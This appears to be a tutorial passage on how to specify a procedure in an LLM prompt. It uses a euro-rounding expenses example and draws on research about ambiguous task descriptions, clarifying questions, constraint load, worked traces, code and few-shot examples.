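Even when the groups differ, it may not be obvious which part of the description causes the difference. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game with a list of whole numbers. A player may erase the number at position *i* if it is not divisible by *i* + 1, and the program has to determine whether the player can erase the whole list. For the list 1, 3, the player can erase the 1 first. If the 3 then moves to position 1, the player can erase it too, because 3 is not divisible by 2. If it stays at position 2, the player is stuck, because 3 is divisible by 3. The description doesn't specify whether positions change after a number is erased, and the answer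 for both sample lists (1, 2, 3 and 7, 7) is "yes" under either reading.

BeSpec has the model rewrite the description as numbered clauses with one requirement each. The model then predicts properties that a correct program should have, and links each to a clause. When some of the sampled programs lack a predicted property, the tool checks whether the original description requires it, then determines whether the fault is in a clause or in the program. In the game, no clause covers the positions after an erasure, so BeSpec adds one.

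Xu and colleagues tested their tool, BeSpec, on harder problems from programming competitions. With GPT-5 mini, it solved an average of 70.6% across six evaluations, compared with 61.8% for SpecFix and 50.7% for a plain request. It used about 105,000 tokens per problem, less than half as many as SpecFix but about 30 times as many as the plain request. Clearer descriptions explain only part of the improvement, because BeSpec also picks the best of its sampled programs. A language model classified the 1,063 failures that remained across the study's three models. It attributed only 37 to a defective description, and most of the others to wrong algorithms, crashes or programs that ran too long. Its classifications matched a researcher's in 80 of 100 sampled cases.

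The same approach works without programs when answers are easy to compare. A user can run the euro prompt repeatedly on 2.50, 2.50, 1.40, preferably in several wordings, and count how many answers are 7, 5 and 6. Asking the model for a program and testing that is a less direct check, because the program may not round the way the model does when it adds the prices itself.

### Asking the model

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but doesn't mention the states or driving. The model gives the flight time between the two European cities. It could have asked what the user meant, or stated its assumptions so that the user could correct them. Stating assumptions also works in automated systems, where nobody is available to answer a question.

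Models do not reliably ask clarifying questions unprompted. According to *ClarifyCoder* (2025), they typically write code even when the problem description leaves something uncertain. Prompting them to ask does not guarantee useful questions. For the description about swapping case, Jia and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 ask clarifying questions and answer them from the examples. Four of its five questions made no difference to the programs, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. The pass rate fell from 10% to zero when these clarifications were added.

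Jia and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, to rewrite it. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the HumanEval+ descriptions, and its pass rate fell by about two percentage points. They suggest the task is difficult because the model has to predict how a change in the text would affect its own programs. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

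A model's questions are still worth adding to the list of decisions. The user can check whether a question matters by adding each possible answer to the prompt in turn and sampling again. If the results don't change, the user can leave the question for later. A model's account of how it interprets the prompt needs a similar check, because the rule a model gives may not match its answers, as Bartsch and colleagues found with number sequences.

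### What defaults already cover

The list of decisions can become long, and many of them may not need stating. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for travel advice was to warn about weather conditions. The researchers collected the requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in model outputs, and kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and automated checks recorded which of the 20 the outputs met.

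The models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations. A procedure's edge cases are conditional in this way, so the models' defaults may be least dependable there. The models also met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so developers had stated many things unnecessarily.

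These defaults were less stable than stated requirements when Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, when the prompt didn't mention making the output easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to do so than the May version.

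### The cost of stating more

The more requirements a prompt contained, the less reliably the models in this study followed each one, so stating everything is not necessarily safest. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19 together, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also followed others less reliably without any obvious conflict.

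An average of this kind can be misleading for a procedure, because a single missed rule may spoil the result. If a model followed each of 19 rules 85% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all 19 in only about 5% of its answers (0.85¹⁹).

Models from 2026 still show this effect, although its size depends a lot on the test. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so there was no particular combination for a prompt writer to avoid. Asking the model to plan first did not help, and letting it correct its answer or make five attempts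 allowed it to handle only one or two more constraints.

Her constraints were artificial, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of words, and the models failed about 29% of the prompts with only one constraint. Ordinary instructions are probably easier to combine.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found much smaller losses when each constraint applied to a particular section of a document. They asked 17 models to write documents from an outline, with up to 80 constraints in all. For the short outlines, the scores of several models changed as follows between the lightest and the heaviest load:

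| Model | Fewest constraints | Most constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 |

No model scored above 0.85 when the constraints applied to the whole response, even though there were far fewer constraints. These scores are weighted averages, so even 0.93 on a heavily constrained document means the model missed something. For many of the constraints, another language model judged whether the response met them, and it agreed only moderately with human judges. Still, the results suggest that a procedure is easier to follow if each rule belongs to a specific step.

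Simple replacement rules resemble the steps of a procedure more than constraints on style do. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model got 95% of the replacements right with up to about 37 or 38 rules, but with only about half as many when the density of words to replace was highest. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that seven models all followed rules less well when the rules came later in the list. Vasileva found almost no effect of position, perhaps because her lists had at most 12 constraints.

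### Deciding what to settle

A prompt should therefore settle the choices that matter for its purpose and that the model's defaults do not reliably settle. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this rule with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. The program scored outputs on all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt. Compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, the selected subsets improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The model was Llama-3.3-70B, which had struggled most with long lists, so a stronger model might gain less.

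If an expenses form prescribes procedure A, the prompt should specify when to round and how to round halves. It should also cover refunds and missing prices if claims may contain them, even if they are rare. It can probably omit the instruction to write the total as a number if the model already does so in every trial.

A default counts as reliable only if it holds on inputs where the choice makes a difference, and under more than one wording. Because defaults can also change between model versions, Yang and colleagues recommend that developers keep checking all the requirements they care about, including those they leave out of the prompt. For a short procedure and a strong model, an extra sentence does little harm, so it makes sense to state a choice when in doubt. In a prompt that already has dozens of rules, each addition may make the model less likely to follow the others, so there is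 more reason to remove rules it follows without being told.

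## Writing the procedure down: names, rules, code and worked traces

Once a user has decided which choices to settle, there are several ways to put the procedure into the prompt. The user can name a known algorithm, state the rules in words, supply code, or show a *trace*, a step-by-step record of the procedure running on one input. For the euro prompt, the four forms might look like this:

| Form | Version of the euro prompt | What it leaves open |
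|---|---|---|
| Name | Add up these prices in whole euros, using half-up rounding | Whether to round each price or only the total |
| Rules | Round each price to the nearest euro, with halves going up, then add | Refunds, missing prices and subtotals |
| Code | `sum(floor(price + 0.5) for price in prices)` | How to turn the receipt into a list of prices |
| Trace | 2.50 becomes 3, total 3; 2.50 becomes 3, total 6; 1.40 becomes 1, total 7 | Whatever this list doesn't contain |

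(In the code, `floor` rounds down to a whole number. Adding 0.5 first has the effect of rounding to the nearest euro, with halves going up.)

The forms are roughly ordered by how much of the procedure they specify. The trace is a partial exception, because it specifies every step for one list of prices but doesn't fully determine the steps for others, while the code covers every list. The main experiments on these forms date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that OpenAI has since replaced. The scores don't carry over to current models, but the experiments are still a good record of which details a written procedure can omit by accident.

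### Naming an algorithm

A name takes only a few words, and it is enough when the model knows the algorithm and the user would accept any common version of it. *Binary search*, for example, finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle number, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating this on what remains. The list 10, 20, 20, 30 has no exact middle, so a search for 20 has to round the middle position. A version that rounds down checks the second number first and reports position 2, while a version that rounds up reports position 3. Both are binary search, so a user who cares which 20 the model reports has to add a rule.

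A model may also be unable to run an algorithm that it can code. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) found that code-davinci-002, the model that also wrote code from the students' descriptions, could write programs that solved their test problems but couldn't reliably work through the same steps itself. One task was to count the swaps that Bubble Sort, a simple sorting algorithm, makes on a list of five digits. With ordinary prompts, the model scored at most 27%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 23%.

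### Rules in words

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, wrote out 30 algorithms from a standard computer science textbook as numbered steps in English. Their prompt for binary search is about fifteen lines long. It specifies that the middle position rounds down, what to do if the middle number is equal to, smaller than or larger than the target, when to go back to step 1, and what to return if the target is missing.

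They also designed the prompts to stop the model from guessing or skipping ahead:

- The model writes down the two values it is comparing before it decides whether they match. For some comparisons, it first subtracts one from the other and then looks at the sign.
- Actual values replace symbols, so a loop continues while "i < 4" rather than "i < n".
- Where a list stays fixed, the prompt gives the value at each position separately, so that the model doesn't have to count along the list.
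- The model numbers each line of its working and may not write "Repeat", "Continue" or an ellipsis in place of a step.
- The prompt includes the first line of the working, because the model might otherwise rephrase the instructions instead of carrying them out.

Zheng and colleagues did not test these devices separately, so we don't know which of them mattered. Using them together, GPT-4 gave the right final answer for all 260 test inputs on the 26 algorithms that needed only simple arithmetic. GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003 were right about 35% and 36% of the time. The inputs were small, usually ten items or fewer. For five of the algorithms, the researchers also compared the intermediate values in GPT-4's working with those from a real program and found no mistakes, which is better evidence that it followed the steps than correct final answers are.

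The other four algorithms needed harder calculations, such as trigonometric functions, and all three models scored zero on them. GPT-4 followed the steps but got the arithmetic wrong, so a clearer description of the steps would not have prevented its errors.

Rules written in words suit a procedure that has no standard name or that non-programmers have to check. They are longer than a name, and their wording can still be ambiguous, as "up" is for a refund.

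### Code and pseudocode

Code settles many of these choices. The expression `floor(price + 0.5)` gives one result for every price, and it rounds a refund of −2.50 to −2. The writer may not have noticed this, and the expenses office may want −3.

Code is this exact only when a computer runs it. A model has to interpret the code, and may do so loosely. In Python, the shorter line `sum(round(price) for price in prices)` is procedure B, but a model that interpreted `round` in its everyday sense would carry out procedure A.

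Zheng and colleagues tested how well models follow code by replacing the English steps with an equivalent Python program and keeping the input data the same. GPT-4's average score fell from 100% to 65.4%. It still scored 100% on several algorithms, including binary search and Bubble Sort, but only 20% on three others and zero on two more, both of which work on networks of connected points. The weaker models also did worse on average with code, though not on every task. With Bubble Sort, GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted correctly every time from the program and 60% of the time from the English steps.

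The English steps also specified which values to write down and how to make each comparison, which an ordinary program does not. That missing working may explain much of GPT-4's loss, so the result does not show that English is a better language for procedures. The results of Jojic and colleagues fit this explanation. In one set of their tests on counting swaps, prompts with either zero or five solved examples scored between 20% and 25%, whether or not they included the program's code.

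Pseudocode has the layout of a program but uses ordinary words for some operations. It clearly shows the order of the steps and the limits of each loop. But a line such as "round the price" is as vague in pseudocode as in a sentence, so the writer still has to define it.

If the model has a tool that runs code, the safest way to use a program is to run it, because the model then only has to copy the prices from the receipt correctly. Existing code is also a good specification when the task is to write more code. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, a post from July 2026, calls source code "the absolute best reference". In its example, the user asks the model to read a library that handles repeated requests exactly as the user wants, and to reproduce that behaviour in another programming language.

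### Worked traces

A trace shows what to do at each step, but the reader has to infer the general rule from particular figures. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, illustrate the problem with the sum 182 + 376. Working from the right, 2 + 6 carries nothing, 8 + 7 carries 1, and the last column carries nothing. A reader who had never learned to add could conclude that a column carries when its total is more than 9, when one of its digits is odd and the other even, or when it is the second from the right. All three rules fit. (The wrong rules that the paper itself suggests do not fit the sum, but its point is sound.)

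They therefore wrote traces that derive every figure. Their prompt for addition works through 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. The first step of the first sum goes like this:

1. Copy out the digits not yet used, [1, 2, 8] and [3, 6, 7], and state how many there are in each list.
2. Take the last digit of each list, 8 and 7, and the current carry, 0.
3. Add them to get 15. Compare 15 with 10, find the remainder on division by 10, which is 5, and put the 5 at the front of the answer.
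4. Work out the new carry as (15 − 5) / 10 = 1.

The next step does the same with [1, 2] and [3, 6]. Because each step drops the digits it has used, the model can always take the last digit in each list and never has to find a digit in the middle of a long number, such as the eleventh. The three sums also cover different cases. In the second, one number has fewer digits than the other, and a final carry adds a fifth digit to the answer.

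Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on sums with answers of up to 19 digits, the longest that fitted in its context, although no answer in the prompt had more than five. At 19 digits, the model got 90.5% right. When the prompt gave the same three sums with only their answers, it got 9.5% right. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew when the prompt explained the usual method in words without a worked sum, and also when the prompt broke the sums into convenient parts (128 + 300 + 67). This model evidently needed the trace as well as the rules.

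The least explicit trace did even worse. It listed the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry at each step, without showing where the carry came from. The researchers suggest that its rigid layout kept the model from using answers it already knew, but didn't make the rule clear enough to follow. Adding the sum for each column improved the results a lot. With the full prompt, accuracy fell after either of two changes: leaving out the calculation of the carry, or making the model find a digit by its position in the number.

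The approach worked for other algorithms too, although less well for subtraction:

| Task | Detailed traces | Best comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 19-digit answers | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction, 14-digit answers | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication, 7-digit answers | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Whether a list of 20 binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Prompt length does not explain the gains. Zhou and colleagues filled an equally long prompt with ordinary solved additions and subtractions, and the model did no better than with a prompt containing six of these problems.

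The wording inside a trace also affects how a model reads it. Replacing most of the English with symbols, so that "Length of FN is 3" became "Len(FN)=3", lowered accuracy slightly. Changing the labels Len and Max to the meaningless VBZ and UXO lowered it further, and changing them to Str and Min, which normally mean "text string" and "minimum", lowered it much further. The figures in the trace were the same in each case, so the model was relying partly on what the labels usually mean. Labelling the sum of the rounded prices "exact total" in a trace for procedure A would therefore be a mistake.

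To check whether the model was following the traces, Zhou and colleagues also put errors into them. When every step had a wrong digit, as in 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the model had not simply ignored the steps and added in its usual way. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether it followed the faulty method or was confused by it. When only a minority of steps had errors, accuracy fell only a little. A model may therefore not follow an unusual step that the prompt shows only once, because the step looks like a mistake.

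Traces make a prompt much longer. The solved sums alone take six short lines, while the full traces take several long lines for each sum. Every branch of the procedure needs its own example, and the best prompt for addition and subtraction together covered every combination of positive and negative numbers. Traces can also interfere with other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues added the addition method to a prompt for word problems, the model became worse at deciding what to add. Using a separate call to a model that only did the additions worked better. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 56%, even though the model set up the problem correctly less often (58% of the time, down from 71%).

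A prompt can save space by leaving out steps that the model can already do. For multiplication, the researchers first measured how well the model could multiply a single digit by a longer number unaided. It was reliable when the longer number had up to three digits, so their trace treats such a product as one step.

### State, counters and stopping tests

Adding two numbers takes a predictable number of steps, but many procedures repeat a step until some condition is met. A prompt for one of these has to show how to tell when to stop. Jojic and colleagues' prompt for Bubble Sort is a good example. Bubble Sort passes through a list, comparing each pair of neighbouring items and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. It repeats this until a pass needs no swaps.

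Their prompt is a full trace for the list 2, 3, 1, 5. After each comparison it restates the *state*, which is the current list, the number of swaps so far and a flag that is "true" if the current pass has included a swap. A sentence before each change gives the reason for it. At the end of each pass, the trace checks the flag. If it is true, another pass begins. Otherwise, the procedure stops and gives the sorted list and the number of swaps.

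With this prompt, code-davinci-002 gave the right number of swaps for 74 of 100 lists of five digits. A second trace of the same list also included the model's position in the list, the number of pairs to compare, and the test for the end of each pass. With that trace in the prompt, the model scored 100 out of 100. The two traces differ in other small ways, but the most likely reason for the gain is that the model no longer had to keep track of its position without writing it down.

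A correct swap count doesn't prove that the model ran Bubble Sort. The number of swaps always equals the number of pairs that start out in the wrong order, and a person could count those directly. In the list 2, 3, 1, 5, those pairs are (2, 1) and (3, 1), so Bubble Sort makes two swaps. Jojic and colleagues scored only the count, though the model's written steps did match Bubble Sort in the example they printed.

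The trace also doesn't make clear what to do with two equal numbers. It swaps a pair unless the first number is smaller than the second. Applied literally, this rule would swap equal numbers on every pass, so the flag would never be false and the procedure would never stop. The problem did not arise because none of the test lists contained a repeated digit. A writer who uses a single trace can easily miss an unspecified case like this, because they see only the cases in the example.

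One answer to this is to build the prompt from fragments. Jojic and colleagues started with the first few steps for 2, 3, 1, 5, broke off in the middle of a sentence, and then added short pieces from runs on other lists, each showing a single change of state. Their version of Bubble Sort has six kinds of change, so six fragments are enough to show each kind once. The fragments don't have to come from sensible runs. One gives the unsorted list 6, 7, 3, 5 as the final list, because its flag is false and the rule is to stop when the flag is false. Prompts of this kind averaged 97–99% on the swap task. In these tests, software also removed the earlier working as the model went along, so its input was only the prompt and the latest state.

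The same approach helped with puzzles that are not usually written as algorithms. Each puzzle gives clues about the order of five objects, such as books on a shelf, and asks about one position. The procedure in the prompt turns the clues into statements about numbers and starts from an arbitrary order. It checks each clue in turn, swaps two objects whenever a clue is false, and repeats until a pass requires no swaps. The model solved 76% of the puzzles with this procedure, compared with 32% for the best earlier result from a GPT-3 model with an ordinary prompt and 20% for guessing.

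Jojic and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure in this prompt is faulty. A swap that satisfies one clue can break another, so the process may loop forever. When that happened, they took the answer after the fourth pass. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the procedure, since the model could have followed it perfectly and still failed.

Writing long traces by hand is tedious, so the researchers had the model do some of the work. They wrote the first few steps, let the model continue, and deleted and corrected the text wherever it went wrong. For one harder algorithm, they gave the model a program, had it produce the trace, checked the trace, and then used it as a prompt. This is still a sensible way to write a trace.

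### What current models still need

These traces got the model to work step by step and specified the steps. Newer models largely work step by step without them. In 2024, GPT-4 already scored 100% on two tasks when given the steps in English. Jojic and colleagues had needed traces for those tasks, on which code-davinci-002 had scored 96% and 93%. Anthropic now reports that Claude handles most multistep reasoning internally, and in several of its models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, a thinking stage is always switched on. The company advises that an instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. These are Anthropic's claims about its own models, but they are consistent with the trend in the older studies.

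The second job remains, because a model cannot work out from the prices 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40 which rounding rule an expenses office uses, however long it thinks. According to Anthropic's field guide, when a prompt leaves something unsettled, Claude has to decide based on its best guess of what the user wants, and longer tasks contain more of these decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who want it to continue without waiting, OpenAI supplies sample instructions to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. The user can then correct a wrong assumption, but the model can only report an assumption if it detects that there was a choice.

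Contradictory instructions are harder to spot, because each may be sensible by itself. Suppose a prompt specifies procedure A and then adds "Make sure the total matches the receipt". For 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40, the receipt shows 6.40 and procedure A gives 7. The model has to ignore one instruction, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. A prompt can also contradict a developer's standing instructions. If the model is supposed to stop at a missing price under the prompt, but assume something reasonable and continue under the standing instructions, it may count the missing price as zero. OpenAI's sample makes an exception for decisions that the user needs to resolve, so it helps to describe the missing price as one of those.

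Two sample prompts in Anthropic's guide conflict in a similar way, and Anthropic's solution is worth copying. One sample allows Claude to take a risky action after a person approves it. The other, for agents that handle payments, forbids Claude to release a payment even with approval. (An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email or a payment system.) Anthropic tells developers that the second rule takes priority for payments and names the two sentences to delete if the agent is supposed to pay, so the developer resolves the conflict before the prompt reaches the model.

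The payments sample is a short operating procedure that closes some loopholes a looser version would leave. For instance, Claude may say that a check was done only if a tool result in the same session showed this before Claude acted. With only the instruction "Confirm that the check was done", Claude could rely on someone's word or on a result that arrived afterwards. Anthropic warns that the text guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything. For an agent that must never pay, it recommends providing a tool that queues payments for a person and no tool that can send money. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude follows the sample. It advises developers to test the sample on their own tasks, because the sample can change how Claude handles ordinary work.

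The same idea applies to the order of steps. Anthropic still recommends splitting a task into separate calls when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce an order. A developer could ask the model only for the rounded prices and let ordinary software add them up. The model could then run Procedure C only by ignoring the request.

According to Anthropic, some models may decline to write out their reasoning on request. They are less likely to decline a request for a table of rounded prices, because the table is part of the result the user wants. GPT-6.2 Astra writes concisely by default, and its progress notes may be collapsed once the answer appears, so the prompt should ask for the table in the final answer.

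The three studies set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), which can make a model's leaning towards procedure A look like a firm rule. OpenAI instructs developers to leave this setting out of requests to GPT-6.2, so they have to rely more on the prompt's wording to get procedure A consistently, and they need to run a test several times.

### A prompt that leaves only procedure A

The following version of the euro prompt is for an expenses claim that may contain refunds, missing prices and subtotals. It consists mainly of rules, with a few figures where a word could have two readings:

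```
Work out the total for the expenses claim under "Items".

1. Use every line that is a purchase or a refund. The price is
   the amount charged for the whole line. Ignore printed
   subtotals and totals.
2. Before adding anything, round each price to the nearest whole
   euro. If it ends in exactly .50, round it up: 2.50 becomes 3
   and 3.50 becomes 4.
3. Round the amount of a refund in the same way, then subtract
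   it: a refund of 2.50 counts as -3.
4. If a line has no readable price, I need to decide what to do.
   Name the line and ask me. Do not give a total.
5. Add the rounded figures. Do not adjust the result to match
   the receipt.
6. In your final answer, list each price with its rounded
   figure, and then give the total.

The expenses form requires rounding item by item, so the total
may differ from the one on the receipt.
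```

Each addition has a purpose:

| Added words | Reason |
|---|---|
| "every line that is a purchase or a refund" and "Ignore printed subtotals and totals" | The model might stop at a subtotal or add it in. |
| "the amount charged for the whole line" | Two coffees at 1.25 could count as 2 (each coffee rounded) or 3 (the line rounded). |
| "Before adding anything" | This excludes procedure C. |
| "to the nearest whole euro" | This excludes dropping the cents. |
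| "round it up: 2.50 becomes 3" | This excludes procedure B. |
| "3.50 becomes 4" | A rule that sends halves to the odd number would also turn 2.50 into 3, but it would turn 3.50 into 3. |
| "a refund of 2.50 counts as -3" | "Up" could mean −2. With −3, a purchase and its full refund cancel out. |
| "I need to decide what to do" | The model might count a missing price as 0, especially if other instructions encourage it to continue. |
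| "Do not adjust the result" | The model might notice the difference from the receipt and correct it. |
| "list each price with its rounded figure" | The user can check each line against the rule. |
| The sentence about the expenses form | It gives the model a basis for deciding cases that the rules don't mention. |

The last addition follows Anthropic's advice to explain the reason for an instruction. In its example, a ban on ellipses is more useful when the prompt explains that a machine will read the text aloud, because Claude can generalise from the explanation. If an expenses claim included a discount on one item, the sentence about the form wouldn't settle how to treat the discount, but it would make clear that the discount is no reason to round only at the end.

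Most users need less than this. If the list contains only ordinary prices, one per line, rule 2 and the first sentence of rule 5 are enough to exclude B and C, and the rest only gives the model more instructions to follow. The refund rule is the user's choice, not part of the definition of procedure A. An office that counts a refund of 2.50 as −2 would need the opposite figure in rule 3.

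## Specifying a procedure by examples

A prompt can also specify a procedure by giving a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as three price lists with their totals, and leaving the model to infer the method. Such examples are quick to write and easy to check. But unlike a trace, they show none of the steps, and several procedures may fit all of them.

### Which candidates remain

Suppose a user wants procedure A (round each price, with halves going up, then add) and gives the example 3.50, 1.00, 2.00 with the total 7. Procedures B and C also give 7, so this example excludes neither. A second example, 2.50, 2.50, 1.40 with the total 7, excludes both, because B gives 5 and C gives 6. Only A remains of the three, and the user may think the prompt is now clear.

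However, the model may be able to run a procedure that the user never considered. *Procedure D* adds the exact prices and rounds the total up to the next whole euro, as someone might when deciding how much cash to take to a shop. It gives 7 for both lists. A third example, with prices of 1.40, 1.40 and 1.40, rules it out because A gives 3, while D rounds the total of 4.20 up to 5.

| Example | A | B | C | D | Candidates left |
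|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50, 1.00, 2.00 gives 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | A, B, C, D |
| 2.50, 2.50, 1.40 gives 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | A, D |
| 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | A |

The *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every example so far. It depends on which candidates were on the starting list, and the user's list may be shorter than the model's. There are possibilities beyond D. In these three examples, the only prices that go up end in exactly .50, so an odd rule that rounds those up and drops the cents from all other prices also gives 7, 7 and 3. Adding the list 1.60, 1.60 as an example would exclude it, since A gives 4 and the odd rule gives 2. An example can also exclude a procedure that nobody listed. The first example excludes dropping the cents from every price, which gives 6, so it is more useful than it seemed.

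No number of examples can show whether the model should round all the prices first or keep a running total, because both procedures compute the same function. If the user cares which one the model uses, the prompt needs rules or a trace.

### How many examples are enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. They studied rules that sort inputs into two classes. A *teaching sequence* for a rule is a series of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other candidate. Some rules need longer sequences than others, and the *teaching dimension* of a list of candidates is the number of examples that the hardest one needs:

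teaching dimension = max over candidates of (length of that candidate's shortest teaching sequence)

The definition assumes only that the learner never adopts a rule that contradicts an example, so the teacher can't rely on the learner's habits or on a private code in which the choice of the first example reveals the rule.

The same definition works for totals. The teaching dimension for A, B, C and D is 1, because one well-chosen list with its total is enough to identify each of them. For the list 2.50, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40, A gives 6, B gives 5, and C and D both give 7, so a total of 6 identifies A and a total of 5 identifies B. The list 2.50, 2.50, 1.40 with a total of 6 identifies C, and the list 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 with a total of 5 identifies D.

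Picking out one rule from a list of N candidates never takes more than N − 1 examples, since each example has to exclude only one rival. Goldman and Kearns describe a case that reaches this limit, restated here with prices. Suppose a shop sells 100 kinds of item and each example shows one item. One candidate rule rounds every price, and each of 100 others exempts one kind of item. One example is enough to teach any rule with an exemption, but teaching the rule without exemptions takes 100, one for each kind of item. If that rule were not on the list, the teaching dimension would fall from 100 to 1. Examples are therefore an efficient way to show an exception, but it is easier to show that there are none by writing "round every price, without exception".

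### People and models with ambiguous examples

Real models may not eliminate candidates this way. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a test of how well people and models identify a task from an ambiguous prompt. Each example is a sentence labelled X or Y, and either of two features could explain the label. If "The researcher is in the museum" is X and "The bear is in the meadow" is Y, then X could mean either that the sentence mentions a person or that it mentions an indoor place. The other two pairs of features are a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, and a proper noun with a negation.

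In the first experiment, the prompt gave one example of each label and a new sentence to label. Either of two features could explain the examples' labels. When the instruction did not name the relevant feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. But people scored 100% when the feature was negation, apparently because the word "not" stood out to them. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes in five of the six tasks. OpenAI's largest instruction-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did much worse, including smaller instruction-trained models and davinci, which was equally large but not instruction-trained.

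The second experiment left the feature unnamed and used up to 20 examples, showing the person or model the correct label after each answer. If the two features vary independently, the chance that both still fit is one in two after two random examples and one in eight after four. Two examples are enough if a teacher chooses them to differ in just one feature. Tamkin and colleagues compared the people and models with an ideal learner that guesses until only one feature fits and then makes no mistakes. All the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner. Text-davinci-002 did better than the people, who were about level with two models that had no instruction training. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this result superhuman, since the participants may have become tired or distracted over 20 questions.

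They also trained davinci further on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it caught up with text-davinci-002. The same training on prompts in which only one feature varied produced no improvement. It thus seems that models can learn to use examples to choose between rules by practicing on ambiguous prompts, at least when there are two simple rules.

### Which rule a model prefers

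When several rules fit the examples, a model's defaults affect which one it follows. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on texts where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. The models were much more likely to label by sentiment than by subject, length or punctuation. In tasks with pairs of texts, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning.

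The researchers then tried to steer text-davinci-002 towards the less usual feature in each pair. On average it followed that feature 31% of the time when the examples were ambiguous:

| Change to the prompt | Followed the intended feature |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Half the examples fit only the intended feature | 52% |
| An instruction names the feature | 55% |
| The labels are words that describe the feature | 55% |
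| Each example explains its label | 64% |

Goldman and Kearns assume a learner that would have dropped the other feature after one contrary example. Text-davinci-002 was given eight and still followed the intended feature only about half the time, although some of its errors may come from difficulty detecting the feature. Instructions did not help davinci at all. The effect of changing the prompt also varied a lot between features. Meaningful labels raised the rate of following the intended feature from 29% to 96% when that feature was whether a text was a government document or fiction, but no change to the prompt worked well when the feature was shared words.

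Another default may be a preference for simple rules. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits, each with a one-digit answer. When the examples fitted two rules, copying the first digit or taking the majority of three other digits, GPT-4 then copied the first digit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. The paper's Bayesian explanation, which it tested on small networks, is that a simple rule gets more weight than a flexible one when both fit, because a flexible type of rule could have produced many different sets of examples, which makes any particular set less probable under it. But networks trained only on the complex tasks showed no such preference.

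The evidence that GPT-4 can pick up the majority rule has a gap like the one that procedure D exposed. As the paper describes these prompts, the majority differed from the first digit in every example and in the final question. The rule "give the opposite of the first digit" therefore fits the examples just as well, gives the same final answer, and is simpler. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much in predicting the result of the euro prompt, because it isn't obvious whether rounding every price or rounding once is simpler.

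### When the examples contradict the instruction

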